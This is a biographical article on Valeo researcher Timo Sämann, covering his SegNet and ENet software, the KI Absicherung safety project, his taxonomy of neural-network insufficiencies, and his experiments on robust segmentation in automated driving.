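# Timo Sämann: Valeo researcher on the safety of neural-network perception in automated driving

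## Education, first software and the move to Valeo

Timo Sämann is an engineer and researcher at the car parts supplier Valeo in Germany. He works on the neural networks that automated vehicles use to interpret camera images, particularly on how these networks fail and what engineers can do about it. Outside the company he is known for papers on the safety of these networks, written partly in the German research project KI Absicherung, and for the SAIAD workshops on safe AI. His earliest public work was free software that made image segmentation run faster.

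### What a perception network does

Before an automated vehicle can plan a movement, it must work out from its sensor data where the road runs and who is on it. Engineers call this perception. For camera images they mostly use a deep neural network (DNN), a program of many layers of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled images until the output matches the labels well enough. Most layers of an image network are convolutions. In a convolution, a small grid of weights, often 3×3, slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is a new image, called a feature map or channel, and the next layer takes a stack of these maps as its input.

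In semantic segmentation the network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The last layer yields one score per class for each pixel, and an operation named ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. Researchers usually grade the result by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to it, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it and $FN_c$ the number it misses. With $C$ classes,

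$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{IoU}_c .$$

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, 90 of them road and 10 a pedestrian. The network marks 8 pixels as pedestrian and is right about 6. For the pedestrian there are 6 hits, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, so the IoU is 6/12, or 50%. For the road it is 88/94, about 94%. The mIoU is then about 72%, although the network labelled 94 of the 100 pixels correctly. The share of correct pixels can stay high even when the network misses much of a pedestrian, because pedestrians take up far fewer pixels than roads. The mIoU gives both classes the same weight.

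A car needs the answer quickly because at 50 km/h it covers almost 14 metres a second. In *ENet*, Paszke, Chaurasia and colleagues (2016) timed two networks on a small Nvidia computer of the kind that fits into a vehicle. The older one, SegNet, took 1,251 milliseconds to process an image of 640×360 pixels, during which the car would travel 17 metres. Their own network, ENet, took 69 milliseconds, during which the car would travel about one metre.

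Sämann's software of 2016 and 2017 dealt only with speed, but a network's output also has to be dependable from one image to the next. Dirt on the lens, overexposure or a sensor fault can make an object vanish from the output for a moment. Sämann, Amende and colleagues (2019) warn in *Robust Semantic Video Segmentation through Confidence-based Feature Map Warping* that such disappearances can have disastrous consequences.

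### Aschaffenburg and the SegNet software

The evidence for Sämann's education before his doctoral work at Ilmenau is a line of code in *ENet in Caffe* (Sämann, 2017). In scripts dated May 2017, he gave his university as "Aschaffenburg University of Applied Sciences", without a degree or subject. He could have been a member of staff there, but he was more likely a student.

By then he had been publishing code for some months. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Alex Kendall and Roberto Cipolla had designed SegNet and released it in a modified version of Caffe, a software framework for neural networks. It worked only with release 2 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, and that release did not support Nvidia's new "Pascal" graphics cards. Sämann took the standard Caffe code and added the layers SegNet needed, so that the network could run with cuDNN 5. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source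 software, dates his repository to 14 December 2016.

Sämann (2017) reports in *This is a modified version of Caffe which supports the SegNet architecture* that the port cut inference time (the time a trained network needs for one image) by 25 to 35% on a Titan X Pascal card. He does not state the baseline, which was presumably the original code on the same card without cuDNN. He also tried cuDNN 6, found no noticeable improvement for SegNet and left the port as it was.

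Along with it, he offered SegNet weights trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes, and a script that removes a whole type of layer from the finished network. Users could download the weights from Kendall's list of models.

That layer is batch normalization, which rescales each feature map so that training runs more steadily. It takes the output $x$ of a convolution, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

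$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta .$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. During training $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ change with every batch of images. Afterwards the user computes them once over the whole training set and they stay fixed, so normalization shrinks to one multiplication and one addition. Write $\gamma' = \gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ and $\beta' = \beta - \gamma'\mu$. The convolution itself computes $x = W * z + b$ from its input $z$, with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Putting this in gives

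$$y = \gamma'(W * z + b) + \beta' = (\gamma' W) * z + (\gamma' b + \beta') .$$

A plain convolution with weights $\gamma' W$ and bias $\gamma' b + \beta'$ therefore gives the same output, so the normalization layer is unnecessary. Suppose there is a single weight of 0.8, a bias of 1, $\mu = 3$, a standard deviation of 4, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The merged weight is then 0.4 and the merged bias is 0, and an input of 10 gives 4 both before and after merging.

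According to Sämann's README, the merger made SegNet around 30% faster. Accuracy is unaffected except for rounding, since the two computations are algebraically identical. Sämann built a working tool from an existing idea. A comment in his code refers to a discussion on SegNet's GitHub page, and the script that computes the fixed means and variances comes from the SegNet tutorial.

Other people used Sämann's port. SegNet's own README referred users to his branch for a newer Caffe and cuDNN 5.1. Another developer, who later moved SegNet to cuDNN 7 in *caffe segnet cudnn7*, credited Sämann for the speed-up and recommended his Cityscapes weights for traffic scenes. The repository had 176 stars and 127 forks (copies other users made to work on) in Ecosyste.ms's 2024 record. That is a respectable following for a specialised port, though the counts don't show what anyone did with it.

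### ENet in Caffe

On 30 May 2017 Sämann added a note suggesting that users who found SegNet too slow try his Caffe version of ENet. Adam Paszke of the University of Warsaw and three co-authors at Purdue University created ENet. Sämann's README lists their paper under the heading "Publication", but he did not co-write it.

Paszke and colleagues give several reasons for ENet's speed. Its first two blocks shrink the image heavily, so nearly all later computation happens on small feature maps. SegNet has an encoder, which condenses the image, and an equally large decoder, which restores it to full size. ENet's decoder is smaller and only refines details. ENet also splits some 5×5 filters into a 5×1 filter followed by a 1×5 filter, which reduces the number of weights from 25 to ten. Other filters have gaps between their weights, so they cover a wider area without extra computation. This raised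 the IoU on Cityscapes by around four percentage points.

The original ran in Torch7, a different framework. Sämann supplied a Caffe with all the layers ENet requires, a script that generates the network's description, test programs in Python and C++, and weights he had trained on the 2,975 finely labelled Cityscapes images with 19 classes. His tutorial takes the user through training the encoder alone and then encoder and decoder together. An optional script gives rare classes such as poles and traffic signs more weight in training. (Its comment promises the median class frequency and the code uses half the mean, which scales all the weights alike and leaves their ratios as they should be.)

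He timed both networks on the same Titan X Pascal, averaging over 100 runs:

| | ENet | SegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image, 1024×512 pixels | 20.4 ms | 66.5 ms |
| Time per image, 1280×720 pixels | 32.9 ms | 114.3 ms |
| Parameters (weights and biases) | 0.36 million | 29.4 million |
| Model size | 1.5 MB | 117.8 MB |

These figures come from the version of *ENet in Caffe* that mentions the model on the site ModelDepot. A copy under the account ckhung, probably of an earlier version, lists 22.4 and 35.0 milliseconds for ENet but the same SegNet values.

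Here ENet has about 80 times fewer parameters than SegNet but is only a little over three times as fast. Paszke and colleagues had measured a much larger advantage on an older Titan X, where ENet took 21 milliseconds at 1280×720 and SegNet took 289. The comparison is loose because the set-ups differ in card, framework and library, but ENet evidently lost some of its speed advantage in Caffe. One likely cause, which its designers had noticed, is that ENet consists of many very small operations, and starting an operation on a graphics card can take longer than carrying it out.

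The README gives no mIoU for the trained weights. Sämann told users to look for more than 80% training accuracy, which is the share of pixels classified correctly. This is a lenient measure, as the pedestrian example showed. The licence allowed only personal and research use.

### First papers at Valeo

By November 2018 Sämann was at Valeo's site in Kronach, in northern Bavaria. His exact starting date is not on record, but it falls after the Aschaffenburg scripts of May 2017. *Efficient Semantic Segmentation for Visual Bird's-eye View Interpretation* (2018) used his public Caffe version of ENet for its experiments. He is the first author, followed by his Valeo colleagues Karl Amende, Stefan Milz, Christian Witt, Martin Simon and Johannes Petzold. The paper does not specify who did which part.

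The application was a view of the car from above, assembled from four fisheye cameras and useful for automated parking. Each view requires four segmentations, which the team wanted to run on a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia board. The bottleneck was ArgMax, a step that Caffe ran on the main processor one pixel at a time and that most publications left out of their timings. Since no pixel's result depends on another's, the team wrote a version for the graphics processor in which each thread handles one pixel. For a 640×400-pixel image, this cut the step from 92 to 0.05 milliseconds and raised the whole network's speed from 5.46 to 11.06 images a second.

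The team also made the network smaller by channel pruning, a method that others had developed for image classification. For a layer with $c$ input channels $X_i$, filters $W_i$, original output $Y$ and $N$ samples, it looks for the channels the layer can best do without:

$$\min_{\beta, W}\ \frac{1}{2N}\Big\|Y - \sum_{i=1}^{c}\beta_i X_i W_i^{T}\Big\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\beta\|_0 \le c' .$$

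Each $\beta_i$ is 1 if the channel stays and 0 if it is removed, and at most $c'$ channels may stay. The norm measures how much the pruned layer's output differs from the original. A few more rounds of training then recover some of the lost quality. The team first pruned the early layers hardest, following the method's inventors, and quality dropped sharply. When they spared the early layers, which have few channels in ENet, quality dropped only slightly.

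Pruning cut the number of parameters from 363,000 to 255,000 and the arithmetic by just under 30%. Speed on the graphics processor rose only slightly, from 11.06 to 11.53 images a second. If the board handles the four camera images in turn, that is fewer than three complete views a second. The mIoU on Valeo's fisheye images fell from 53.8 to 51.4%, while the share of correct pixels rose slightly, from 94.04 to 94.12%.

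The values for single classes explain how both can be true:

| Class | IoU before pruning | IoU after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Car | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| Person | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Bicycle | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Pole | 30.7% | 23.4% |
| Motorcycle | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Rider | 13.6% | 7.3% |

Sämann and colleagues conclude that the score fell slightly, and only for small classes. That is generous, since trucks and buses also lost four to five points, and the values for riders and motorcycles, already poor, roughly halved. Such losses may be acceptable in a paper about efficiency, but they are a bad trade-off for a car in traffic, where the network must not miss a rider.

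Within months, *Complexer-YOLO* (Simon, Amende and colleagues, 2019) also used the segmentation model, to help detect objects in data from a lidar, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points. Sämann is fifth of the paper's eight authors. The detector built on an earlier one from *Complex-YOLO* (Simon, Milz and colleagues, 2018), which he did not co-author. Horst-Michael Groß, a professor at the Ilmenau University of Technology, co-authored both papers and later wrote the 2019 video-segmentation paper with Sämann, Amende and Milz.

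Complexer-YOLO divides the space ahead of the car into small boxes, about 8 by 8 by 19 centimetres. Sämann's earlier model segments the camera image. The program then projects the lidar points into the image and gives each box the most common class among its points. A DNN predicts the position, size and orientation of each object from this grid, and a tracker follows the objects over time. To find out what the classes contribute, the team trained the detector with different inputs and compared mean average precision, a score that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms. On validation data from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the detector scored 34.14% with the classes, about two points more than with the strength of the laser echo (32.39%) or mere occupancy of the boxes (31.93%).

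In the paper's own table for the KITTI test set, Complexer-YOLO is well behind a competing method, AVOD-FPN, in 3D detection, although the abstract describes its results as on a par with the best in all related categories. For cars at medium difficulty it reached 49.44%, against 71.88% for AVOD-FPN, and for pedestrians 15.32% against 42.81%. It was faster, processing 15.6 images a second to AVOD-FPN's 10. Simon and colleagues attribute much of the gap to KITTI's evaluation scripts, which they say count detections in regions marked as irrelevant as errors. When they tried to filter out such detections, the results improved by 1.3% on average, far too little to close a gap of more than twenty points.

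## A strategy for safer perception networks, 2019 to 2022

### KI Absicherung

Sämann's first papers dealt with speed and accuracy. In July 2019, Valeo joined KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a project on how a manufacturer can show that a perception network is safe enough for the road. The project ran for 36 months, until 30 June 2022, and used pedestrian detection as its test case.

According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project's budget was €41 million, of which the German economics ministry paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy and scientific coordinator. The other partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, the suppliers Bosch, Continental, ZF and Valeo, and technology firms, universities and research institutes. The partners wanted to agree on an evidence-based method for arguing that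 an AI function is safe, and to bring it to the committees that write the standards.

In Valeo's final report, *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, Nagel (2022) compares the project's methods with medical diagnosis, in which a doctor can observe a patient from outside, take a measurement or intervene in the body. External methods vary a network's input and observe its output, introspective methods examine its inner workings, and a third group changes the network itself. A fourth group combines these approaches.

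Valeo worked in all five subprojects. It led the work packages on detecting pedestrians with camera and lidar together (1.4), on introspective methods (3.4) and on describing the range of situations a network must handle (4.1). Nagel lists 34 person-months for package 3.4, where Valeo studied heatmaps, feature maps and calibration. Valeo had finished its own research there by the end of 2020, because the remaining effort had moved to another package. It continued to lead package 3.4, holding weekly calls and reviewing the partners' code and documentation.

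Nagel assigns these roles to Valeo, not to individuals. Sämann may well have led package 3.4, since he was publishing on feature maps and confidence at the time, but that is an inference. His documented part is smaller. The report's data sheet lists him as second author after Alexander Nagel, and an entry for July 2019 records that he presented results from the project's internal summer school.

### Why the existing standards fell short

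ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. But a deep neural network can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. In 2019, ISO addressed such cases in ISO/PAS 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality").

In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), Sämann, with Peter Schlicht and Fabian Hüger of Volkswagen, found ISO/PAS 21448's treatment of machine learning inadequate for highly automated driving (HAD). It covered machine learning only at level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where a human driver watches the system and steps in when it errs, and they found it too general for practical use. The draft standard UL 4600 and an industry white paper contained useful guidelines but no concise overview of where the weaknesses of a deep neural network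 (DNN) come from.

They wanted such an overview for the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety goals in a stated setting. For example, if the goal is that a car does not hit pedestrians in town, engineers break it into requirements, such as that the network detects pedestrians in rain, and support each with evidence, such as test statistics or records of the design process. Much of the argument must address the network's errors, so the engineers need to know which weaknesses to expect and how to counter them.

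The paper summarises a diagram of methods and performance measures. According to Nagel, the diagram filled about 16 A4 pages and came mainly from Valeo, which also led the paper. Sämann was the only Valeo author, so he was presumably the main author. Valeo submitted the paper to CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, but Nagel's list of publications includes it only as a preprint dated 20 February 2020.

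### From cause to failure

Sämann and colleagues sort the causes of a network's weaknesses into nature (inherited) and nurture (acquired). Inherited causes lie in the principles of current AI, which may never yield anything like common sense. They expect no quick remedy and accept these causes as given. Acquired causes, such as an unbalanced data set, arise during development. They can come from the specification of the data and the operational design domain (ODD, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work), the choice of network design, training, or the steps after training. They count network design as acquired because, they claim, all designs rest on the same principles.

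Both kinds of cause lead to what they call DNN insufficiencies, systematic and latent weaknesses of the network. They distinguish five:

- **Lack of generalization:** performance drops when the input differs statistically from the training data. The difference can lie within the ODD, as with unfamiliar clothing or weather, or outside it, as when a network trained on European cities has to work in Asia. A new lens or camera angle can have the same effect.
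- **Lack of robustness:** performance drops when something disturbs the input, such as dust, raindrops, squashed insects or lost data packets. Adversarial attacks also belong here. In these, someone alters an image or puts a sticker on an object so that the network goes wrong while people notice nothing suspicious.
- **Lack of explainability:** nobody can determine rigorously which features and rules led to a result.
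- **Lack of plausibility:** the output makes no sense, for example a pedestrian of impossible size or in a physically impossible place. Wrong answers with high confidence also count.
- **Lack of efficiency:** the network needs too much time, memory or computation. This affects safety because a car's computer has limited capacity, and a heavy network may leave no room for a second one as backup.

An insufficiency stays hidden until particular input data, called the triggering event, turn it into an error. An error is a measurable malfunction of the network: a missed or falsely detected object, a wrong position, an unreliable confidence value or an output that comes too late. A failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking.

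Many errors never become failures. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), by Willers, Sudholt and two other Bosch engineers in the same project, gives the example of a car at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to get there, so the network would have many more images in which to find the person.

### Safety mechanisms and metrics

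A safety mechanism is any analysis or change that reduces an insufficiency. Sämann and colleagues arrange the mechanisms by stage of development:

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Network design | Automatic search for designs that also score well on safety; networks that use the sequence of video images; several networks in parallel; fusion of camera and lidar |
| Preparing the data | Adding adversarial examples; adding cropped, rotated or noisy copies of images |
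| Training | Giving more weight to safety-relevant objects; training a small network on the output of a better one |
| After training | Calibration, which corrects excessive confidence |
| Testing and verification | Heatmaps; mathematical proofs of safe behaviour; deliberate search for inputs that confuse the network |
| Operation | Uncertainty estimates; detection of input unlike the training data |
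| Maintenance | Adapting the network to new sensors and new kinds of object; reporting failures |

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a result. It might show that a network recognises pedestrians by only one part of the body and will therefore miss them when something hides that part. Weighting all classes equally in training gives the best benchmark scores, but not necessarily the safest network.

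Some entries are little more than reminders of unsolved problems. Mathematical proofs do not yet scale to the networks that cars use, sampling-based uncertainty estimates take too long to compute, and the paper has no recommendation for teaching a network to recognize new objects without making it worse at recognizing old ones.

Four kinds of metric should show whether a mechanism works. Prediction quality metrics, such as IoU, compare the output with the correct answer. Efficiency metrics measure running time, computation and memory, with or without the added mechanisms. Safety metrics use information from inside the network, such as heatmaps or uncertainty maps. Data metrics measure how densely the data cover the ODD and how accurate the labels are. Sämann and colleagues acknowledge that there was hardly any research on safety metrics and that they knew of no solid way to measure coverage.

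For example, a pedestrian may step into the road while mud on the camera lens hides their legs. The inherited cause is that the network has learned correlations between pixels and labels, but not that a person still has legs when they are hidden. The acquired cause is a training set recorded with clean lenses. Together they produce a lack of robustness that tests on clean images will not reveal. The mud is the triggering event, and the error is a false negative, meaning the network's output omits the pedestrian. If the lidar detects the pedestrian, the error has no further consequence. If the car relies on the camera alone and does not brake, the error becomes a failure.

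Engineers could have intervened at several stages by adding artificial mud to the training images, checking heatmaps for excessive reliance on legs, or installing a monitor that detects unusual input and slows the car down. To judge the artificial mud, they would compare the pedestrian IoU on clean and muddy test images. They would also time the monitor, use heatmaps to measure how much the network now relies on the whole body, and count the training images with dirt in different parts of the view.

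### How well the scheme holds up

Lack of robustness and lack of generalization overlap in the muddy lens example. If the training set contains no mud, the image is both disturbed and unlike the training data, so it fits both categories equally well. This does little harm in a checklist, but it makes it harder to assign a test result to one category.

Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories of DNN insufficiencies are comprehensive, but they offer no proof. A large omission is unlikely, because the categories cover a network's input, inner workings, output and hardware needs. They define an insufficiency as latent and as causing an error when triggered, and two of the categories fit this definition badly. A network that is too slow is usually too slow on every image, and opacity makes a network's errors harder to find but need not cause any.

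A more serious problem is that they equate reducing insufficiencies with increasing safety. This contradicts their own distinction between error and failure, since removing a thousand harmless errors makes no pedestrian safer. The remedies can also conflict. When Sämann's team at Valeo pruned ENet in 2018, the network became more efficient, but its score for riders nearly halved. The scheme offers no way to weigh such trade-offs.

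The paper's largest gap is the concrete link between mechanisms and insufficiencies, which a safety engineer would need but the paper explicitly leaves to future work. It also states that industry should not use it as a comprehensive and valid strategy.

Willers and colleagues had supplied such a link a few weeks earlier by listing nine "safety concerns" and assigning countermeasures to each. The two groups knew each other. Schlicht reviewed the Bosch paper, and Sämann and his co-authors thank two of the Bosch engineers for discussions. The right-hand column below gives the part of Sämann's scheme closest to each concern.

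| Concern (Willers and colleagues) | Main countermeasures | Nearest part of Sämann's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Data do not represent the real world | Planned data collection, testing | Generalization |
| The world changes over time | Reliable confidence values, regular updates | Generalization, maintenance |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Methods that look inside the network | Explainability |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Planned data collection, testing, updates | Generalization |
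| Unreliable confidence | Reliable confidence values, testing | Plausibility |
| Brittleness | Defences against attacks, testing | Robustness |
| Test data too similar to training data | Rules for splitting the data | Testing, in passing |
| Poor labels | Labelling rules | Data metrics |
| Metrics that ignore safety | Evaluation by safety relevance | Safety metrics, in another sense |

The Bosch list has no entry for efficiency or for physically impossible objects, but it covers mistakes in the evaluation better. If the muddy test images come from the same drive as the training images, the network will look more robust than it is, and a reader using Sämann's categories would not be prompted to check for this. Willers and colleagues also want metrics that count a missed pedestrian near the car more heavily than one far away, whereas Sämann's safety metrics measure what happens inside the network.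 Their list also separates concerns that cause errors from concerns that only make safety hard to assess, which avoids the difficulty with explainability.

Their table doesn't show how much of each countermeasure is enough. They call this an open question and note that the threshold for counting a network as safe often cannot be calculated.

### A template for the argument, and a survey

The next step was to build the insufficiencies into an assurance case. In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues (2020) use automatic emergency braking for pedestrians as their example. They derive safety requirements top-down from each insufficiency, breaking them into smaller ones, and sort the available evidence bottom-up by whether it comes from development, verification and validation, or the wider system. For the muddy lens,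 a requirement might be that detection stays stable under ordinary soiling. The evidence could be a record of the artificial mud used in training, test results on muddy images, and a lidar as backup.

Their list of insufficiencies is shorter than the strategy paper's: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. It omits efficiency, and the term "incorrect internal logic" puts the focus on the faulty reasoning behind an implausible output rather than on the output itself. They did not evaluate how much each method contributes to the argument, so that question remained open here too.

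Sämann, the third of seven authors, had a limited share in the paper. The first author, Gesina Schwalbe of Continental, states in her doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), that she wrote more than half of the content, focusing on the insufficiencies and the argument structure. Nagel confirms that Continental led the work and adds that the paper describes extensions to the diagram behind the strategy paper. Sämann's clearest contribution is therefore the earlier work that it extends. There is no record of which passages he wrote.

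The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and as a book chapter in 2022, is a much larger joint work with 41 authors. They are listed in nearly alphabetical order after the first, Sebastian Houben, so Sämann's place as 31st does not indicate how much he contributed. The survey reviews practical methods for AI safety at length, while the strategy paper has a paragraph or less on each mechanism. It grew out of the project's report on the state of research, for which the partners divided up the topics. According to Nagel, Valeo drafted subchapters on temporal consistency, safety metrics and multi-task networks. Sämann had published on temporal consistency and had just proposed safety metrics as a category, so he probably worked on at least those two.

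### Later use

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner use the taxonomy by Sämann and his co-authors, including all five categories and the division into nature and nurture. They prefer it to the lists in two newer ISO documents because it is specific to DNNs and translates directly into risks for automated driving. However, they take their definition of an insufficiency from Sämann's paper with Schwalbe.

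They assessed each category with two established procedures. The first, from ISO 26262, rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. The second, from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, rates an attack by its impact and feasibility. In the security analysis, they rated generalization and robustness as high risks, explainability and plausibility as medium, and efficiency as medium or low.

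Pavlitska and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts. The exercise shows that the categories work as a checklist, but it does not test whether they are complete. The entries for robustness cover only deliberate attacks, so there is no separate row for ordinary problems such as mud on a lens. This use is also not fully independent of the project, since Svetlana Pavlitska is evidently the Svetlana Pavlitskaya who co-wrote the survey.

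Others also used the Bosch vocabulary. One of the project's later workstreams was named "Brittleness of DNNs", a term from the list by Willers and colleagues. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) continued that approach and warned that a measurement must capture the concern it is supposed to address.

Standards have partly caught up. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. The properties it covers include robustness, generalization, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness, and its recommendations include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. Pavlitska and colleagues are inconsistent on explainability, which their text lists as covered but their comparison table leaves blank. They do not list plausibility among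 the topics covered.

It is unknown whether Sämann's categories influenced ISO/PAS 8800. They could have reached the committee, because the partners in KI Absicherung planned to present their results to it, and Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo identifies Florent Meurville, a Valeo safety expert, as one of its French representatives. But robustness and generalization were common terms in machine learning long before 2020, so their appearance in the document is not evidence of borrowing.

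A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, builds on KI Absicherung and three related projects, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025). It extends the safety argument to the whole life of an AI function, from planning to monitoring on the road. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards the project draws on. Valeo is again a partner.

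## Experiments on making segmentation networks more reliable, 2019 to 2022

Sämann tried out several of the strategy paper's remedies himself, beginning with the use of video.

### Carrying information over from earlier images

Most segmentation networks process each image of a video separately, so a burst of lost data can make them miss a pedestrian they had clearly marked a moment earlier. In their 2019 paper on feature map warping, Sämann and colleagues use earlier images wherever the network has low confidence in its result for the current one. They presented the work in Kaiserslautern on 8 October 2019. A workshop version, *Leverage Temporal Consistency for Robust Semantic Video Segmentation* (2019), is from the machine-learning conference ICML in Long Beach, and the university in Ilmenau hosts it under Sämann's name.

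The team used ENet, trained on Valeo's fisheye images with 17 classes, so it outputs 17 feature maps. A confidence map holds the network's confidence in the highest-scoring class at each pixel.

The car and other road users move between images, so the old maps no longer line up with the new image. Another network, FlowNet2, estimates the optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. The program then shifts the feature maps and confidence maps of the two previous images to match the current one. The team took this warping from earlier work by Gadde, Jampani and Gehler and added its own rule for mixing the old and new maps.

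Where the current confidence exceeds a threshold, the program keeps the current scores. Elsewhere it looks at the two earlier images, after lowering their confidence by 10% and 20% because older information is less relevant. If the higher of these values, $c_1$, also exceeds the current confidence $c_0$, the program mixes the scores with the weights

$$w_0 = \frac{c_0}{c_0 + c_1}, \qquad w_1 = 1 - w_0 .$$

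Suppose the only classes are road and person, and interference covers part of a pedestrian. At one pixel the current scores are 1.4 for road and 1.0 for person, or 60% confidence in road. In the previous image they were 1.0 and 3.1, or 89% confidence in person, which the deduction lowers to 80%. The weights are 0.43 for the current scores and 0.57 for the previous ones. The mixed scores are about 1.2 for road and 2.2 for person, so the pixel is still classified as person.

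The test data were 1,200 fisheye images from a German city centre. In a second copy, the team disturbed 412 of them with random patterns, the effects of lost data packets, or adversarial patterns. The method needed no retraining. These are the IoU values in percent:

| | Clean, ENet alone | Clean, with warping | Disturbed, ENet alone | Disturbed, with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes (mIoU) | 62.4 | 63.2 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
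| Person | 44.0 | 45.4 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| Wall | 65.0 | 68.0 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Rider | 40.1 | 39.1 | 29.8 | 37.2 |
| Traffic light | 47.9 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 45.5 |
| Pole | 39.1 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 36.7 |

Warping recovered about half of the performance lost to the disturbances. It worsened the segmentation of poles and traffic lights in both sets, because a small error in the optical flow can shift a thin object out of place. It also cannot help with an object that has just come into view. When the team mixed in old maps at every pixel regardless of confidence, performance on clean images fell below that of ENet alone.

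The reference labels came from a larger network rather than from people, so the scores measure agreement with that network. An error that both networks make counts as correct. One example, noted in a caption in the workshop version, is a road marking that both ENet and the larger network got wrong. The team also used a threshold of 70% for the clean images and 80% for the disturbed ones, whereas a car would need one setting for both. The paper gives no running time, although ENet's main attraction was speed and the optical flow requires a second network.

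Linking video frames is still a research topic. Varghese, Fabian Hüger (a former co-author of Sämann's) and colleagues (2026) write that existing models still process frames independently. Their method links frames by extending the network's attention mechanism, which relates parts of an image to each other, across several frames.

### Calibration

The mixing rule depends on reliable confidence values. Those values come from softmax, a function that turns a pixel's class scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the pixels with 80% confidence are classified correctly, but modern networks tend to be overconfident.

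The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from this ideal. One sorts the $n$ pixels of an image into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the share of correct pixels in each bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

In an example with 100 pixels in two bins, the network is 95% confident about 80 pixels and classifies 72 of them correctly, which is 90%, so the gap is 5 points. It is 70% confident about the other 20 and classifies 10 correctly, which is 50%, so the gap is 20 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the pixels gives an ECE of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

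Sämann and colleagues used five bins and averaged the result over all images. To correct the overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, an existing method that divides all scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. For two classes with scores of 3 and 1, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in the leading class from 88% to 73%. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling alone does not change the segmentation.

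This lowered the ECE from 1.9 to 1.1, presumably in percent. The team found no published values for segmentation to compare it with. Like the share of correct pixels, the ECE can look good even when the network is far too confident about pedestrians, because they take up few pixels.

The paper ends with a plan to replace softmax with better estimates of uncertainty. According to Nagel, Valeo later compared softmax with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The difference was usually small, so Valeo regarded softmax as the less computationally demanding alternative.

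### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The strategy paper also listed detecting input unlike the training data. Sämann and Gross (2023) describe a monitor for this purpose in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*. They had already presented the work at a workshop in January 2021. Valeo's final report describes the same experiment without naming anyone, but the 2023 paper connects it to Sämann.

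They took DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network, and added a second decoder that tries to reconstruct the input image. The original weights stayed fixed, so the segmentation did not change. The decoder practises only on familiar images and should therefore do worse on unfamiliar ones. The measure of its success is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), computed from the mean squared error (MSE) between image and reconstruction:

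$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} .$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.05 gives 13.

The project's own images had too little variety in weather and light, so the experiment used Synthia, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The training set contained 2,392 dawn images. The test set contained 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and 13,921 images in conditions such as night, fog, rain and summer. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so a single image's score was often not enough to tell which group it belonged to. Averaging the scores over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely.

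At Synthia's five images a second, 50 images take ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres. That may be quick enough to notice nightfall, but not to react to a sudden patch of fog. The perfect score rests on little data, since the dawn images yield only 35 averages if the windows do not overlap. Sämann and Gross also judged the separation from the test images instead of fixing a threshold beforehand. A network for a real car would train on far more than dawn, which would make it harder to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

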